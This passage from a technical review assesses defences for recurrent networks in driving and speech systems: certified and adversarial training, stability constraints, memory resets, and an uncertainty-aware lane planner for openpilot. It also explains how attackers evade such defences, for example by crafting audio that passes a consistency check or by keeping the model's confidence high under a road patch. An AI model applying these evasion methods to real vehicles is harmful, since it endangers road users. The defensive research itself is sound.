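| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD | Under adaptive attack | Certified | Seconds per pass through the data |
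|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 44.7% | 30.3% | 0.4% | 9 |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 75.9% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 1.0% | 23 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 76.0% | 62.1% | 46.9% | 0.7% | 153 |
| Certified for one frame (Cert-RNN) | 74.6% | 36.2% | 23.2% | 0.7% | 14,393 |
| Certified for all frames (RNN-Guard) | 73.9% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 65.3% | 3,487 |

Adversarial training helped, with moderate drawbacks. But the network trained with PGD lost another 15 percentage points when the attacker adapted to it, so testing with PGD alone had greatly overstated its robustness. Training against one-frame attacks gave no protection when the attacker altered every frame.

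The last row contains a contradiction. If 65.3% of the reviews are provably safe, no attack within the same budget can push accuracy below 65.3%, yet the adaptive attack pushed it to 56.8%. All six networks trained on these reviews show the same contradiction. Either the two tests used different budgets, or one of them contains an error. Until this is resolved, the certified figure can't be relied on.

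Certified training for all frames also took about 370 times as long as ordinary training. On a larger set of reviews, one pass took almost 13 hours instead of 140 seconds, and accuracy without an attack fell by seven points.

These networks give a single label at the end, so the results do not show whether training helps the memory recover after an attack. To train for that, a developer could stop the perturbation partway through each sequence and penalise errors at the later, clean steps. The loss could also give more weight to errors in dangerous traffic, because an unweighted loss penalises a steering error on an empty road as much as the same error beside a lorry.

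### Making disturbances die out

A developer can also train the network to forget disturbances. Hamelbeck and Schiffer add a penalty to the training loss that rises steeply when $\|W\|$, the most the recurrent matrix can stretch a vector, exceeds 1, and they stop training only once $\|W\|$ is below 1. Every disturbance in a plain RNN then shrinks at every step. This also rules out the divergence condition of Deka and colleagues, which requires a unit to feed back on itself with a weight above 1. Comparable stability conditions exist for GRUs and LSTMs.

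The cost is that true information fades by the same rule. Suppose that a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and stays hidden for two seconds, or 40 frames at 20 frames a second. The table shows the most that can remain of a piece of information, true or false, if each step shrinks it by at least a given factor:

| Largest factor per step | Left after half a second | Left after two seconds |
|---|---|---|
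| 0.90 | 35% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% |

To keep half of the information about the pedestrian for two seconds, the network needs a factor of about 0.983. If an attacker plants a false pedestrian along the same direction of the memory, it also loses half its strength in two seconds. After an attack erases a real pedestrian from memory, the constraint does make the attacked network converge with a clean one, but partly because the clean network forgets the pedestrian too.

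A system could store such facts in a separate list of objects and delete an entry only when the sensors confirm that the place is empty. The recurrent state could then fade quickly, but attackers could target the list itself, as the attack on Apollo's tracker shows.

Stability constraints therefore limit corruption of the network's memory, but they don't protect against errors at dangerous moments. If a car is half a second from a collision, even an error that fades quickly can last long enough to cause a crash.

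### Training a driver against an attacker

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy for dangerous moments. As in *Less is More*, a simulated car turns left across traffic while a learned attacker, rewarded only for collisions, alters the car's readings. Such an attacker can spread an attack over several steps instead of aiming for the largest immediate error.

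The driving model was trained under two constraints. On clean readings, it must avoid actions that the attacker estimates are likely to lead to a collision, which keeps training under attack from spoiling normal driving. On altered readings, it must act much as it would on clean ones, which keeps small changes to the readings from causing large changes in acceleration.

These are the shares of turns completed without a collision:

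| Driving policy | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ordinary training | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| DARRL, an earlier robust method | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| The new policy | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

Fan and colleagues report a relative improvement of 27.9% at the largest budget, or 19 percentage points. Without an attack, the new policy drove about 4% slower than the fastest policy.

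Both robust policies did better at a budget of 0.05 than at 0.03. That should be impossible against the strongest attack, since an attacker who may change the readings by up to 0.05 can always choose a smaller change. The attack at 0.05 evidently missed some weaknesses that the attack at 0.03 found, so the 87.2% is probably too high. A better test would be to train several new attackers against the finished policy and report the worst result.

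The policy acts on current readings, and the paper describes no recurrent memory, so the experiment is evidence only about dangerous moments. For a recurrent driving policy, the second constraint would have to compare hidden states as well as actions, because two identical accelerations can leave very different information in memory.

### Checks for consistency over time

Other defences try to detect attacks while the network runs, without changing the network itself. One check for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording by itself and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two mostly agree for ordinary speech, but they often differ for attacked speech because the attack depends on how the whole recording passes through the network's memory.

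Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, designed an attack to pass this check. Their target was DeepSpeech, which has one LSTM that reads forwards and another that reads backwards. They added a term to the attacker's loss that makes the gates depend less on the hidden state and more on the current input. In the notation of the LSTM equations, it is

$$\sum_{z \in \{f, i, o, c\}} \sum_t \left( \|W_z h_{t-1}\|^2 - \|U_z x_t\|^2 \right)$$

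On 100 recordings, the partial and full transcripts disagreed less under the new attack than under a standard one in most settings, which made the new attack harder to detect.

The result shows why a defence needs testing against attackers who know how it works. The check had caught a variety of strong attacks, but Liu and Ditzler knew what it measured and could account for that when optimising their attack.

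They passed it, however, by making the network rely less on its memory. An attacker who wants one altered frame to affect steering two seconds later needs that memory, so the same method might defeat the purpose of the attack. The attacker would then have to create a false memory that also looks consistent, which is harder.

The speech check would need changes to work in a car. A driving network reads only forwards, so removing later frames cannot change its earlier outputs. A developer could instead remove the oldest frames by running a second copy of the network, starting with an empty memory, on only the last two seconds of frames. A difference between its current output and the original network's would show that older memory is affecting the original's output, but not whether that memory is false. The original might be braking for a pedestrian who really is behind the van. If an attack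 had erased the pedestrian from the original's memory, the two outputs would match and both would be wrong.

### Resetting or shortening the memory

Regularly resetting the network's state puts a firm limit on how long a false memory can last. If the car resets the state every two seconds, a false memory planted at a random time lasts one second on average. An attacker who knows the schedule can plant one just after a reset so that it lasts the full two seconds, so the resets should come at unpredictable times.

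Each reset also erases accurate information. The robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube was markedly slower for a few moves after each reset. Hamelbeck and Schiffer found that their networks were most sensitive over the shortest sequences, where errors in the initial state still matter, and that this effect had mostly disappeared after about ten steps. They had trained those networks for stability, and a network with a longer memory would probably take longer to settle.

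A fixed window removes old frames without sudden resets. Kumar and colleagues guarantee a limit on lost performance that shrinks in proportion to the window's length. In the earlier example, it falls from 0.40 with ten frames to 0.20 with five and 0.08 with two. Their method takes little compute because it needs only one noisy copy of each input, while similar methods for single images need about a million. But their main attack experiments used speech and motion data with a window of only two inputs, and the noise can make a model less accurate.

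Resets and short windows both address corrupted memory, but they may make a dangerous moment worse if they have just discarded information the car needs.

### Redundant sensors and uncertain lanes

A second sensor helps most if the attacker cannot alter it and it can trigger a response by itself. In the cruise-control attack, emergency braking with its own camera prevented some of the collisions. It acted when a collision was near, but it did not correct the false distance in the main network or protect that network's memory. If a system instead merges radar and camera data before they enter a shared memory, a false camera image may still corrupt that memory.

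Planning can also account for possible errors by the network. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, added such planning to openpilot and tested it against the dirty-road patch of Sato and colleagues. They had noticed that openpilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch.

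When confidence falls below a threshold, their system estimates how uncertain each point of the lane line is. Part of the estimate comes from the network, which predicts its own error. The rest comes from running the network 20 times with a random fifth of its units switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. The planner then moves each lane line inwards by the uncertainty and blends a path between these cautious lines with openpilot's own path:

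$$\text{path} = (1 - c)\,\text{cautious path} + c\,\text{openpilot's path}$$

where $c$ is the confidence. At a confidence of 0.3, the cautious path gets 70% of the weight. The system also keeps its last seven outputs, covering 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident one. Finally, it brakes.

On recorded motorway images, the patch pushed the original openpilot more than 1.5 metres sideways, and the defence cut this by about 66.8%, to roughly half a metre. A car leaves its lane at 0.735 metres, so the defence would keep it inside. The car could not change speed in the recordings, so braking played no part in that result. In a closed-loop simulator, where the car could brake, the defence cut the deviation from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch.

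This is good evidence that a planner can reduce the harm from a wrong output, and the system still ran at about 20 frames a second. It protects the car in a dangerous moment, much as the rule-based overrides in the CARLA agents do, but it doesn't repair a recurrent state. The stored outputs help somewhat against very short attacks, since the planner can use one from before the attack began, but after 0.35 seconds every stored output may come from the attacked network.

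Jiao and colleagues used patches that were designed to fool the original openpilot, not to avoid lowering its confidence. An attacker who knew about the defence could add a term to the loss that keeps confidence high, as Liu and Ditzler did for consistency. The planner would then never switch to the cautious path, and the store of recent outputs might keep a wrong output that has high confidence. An attacker could also lower the confidence on purpose to make the car brake hard with traffic behind it.
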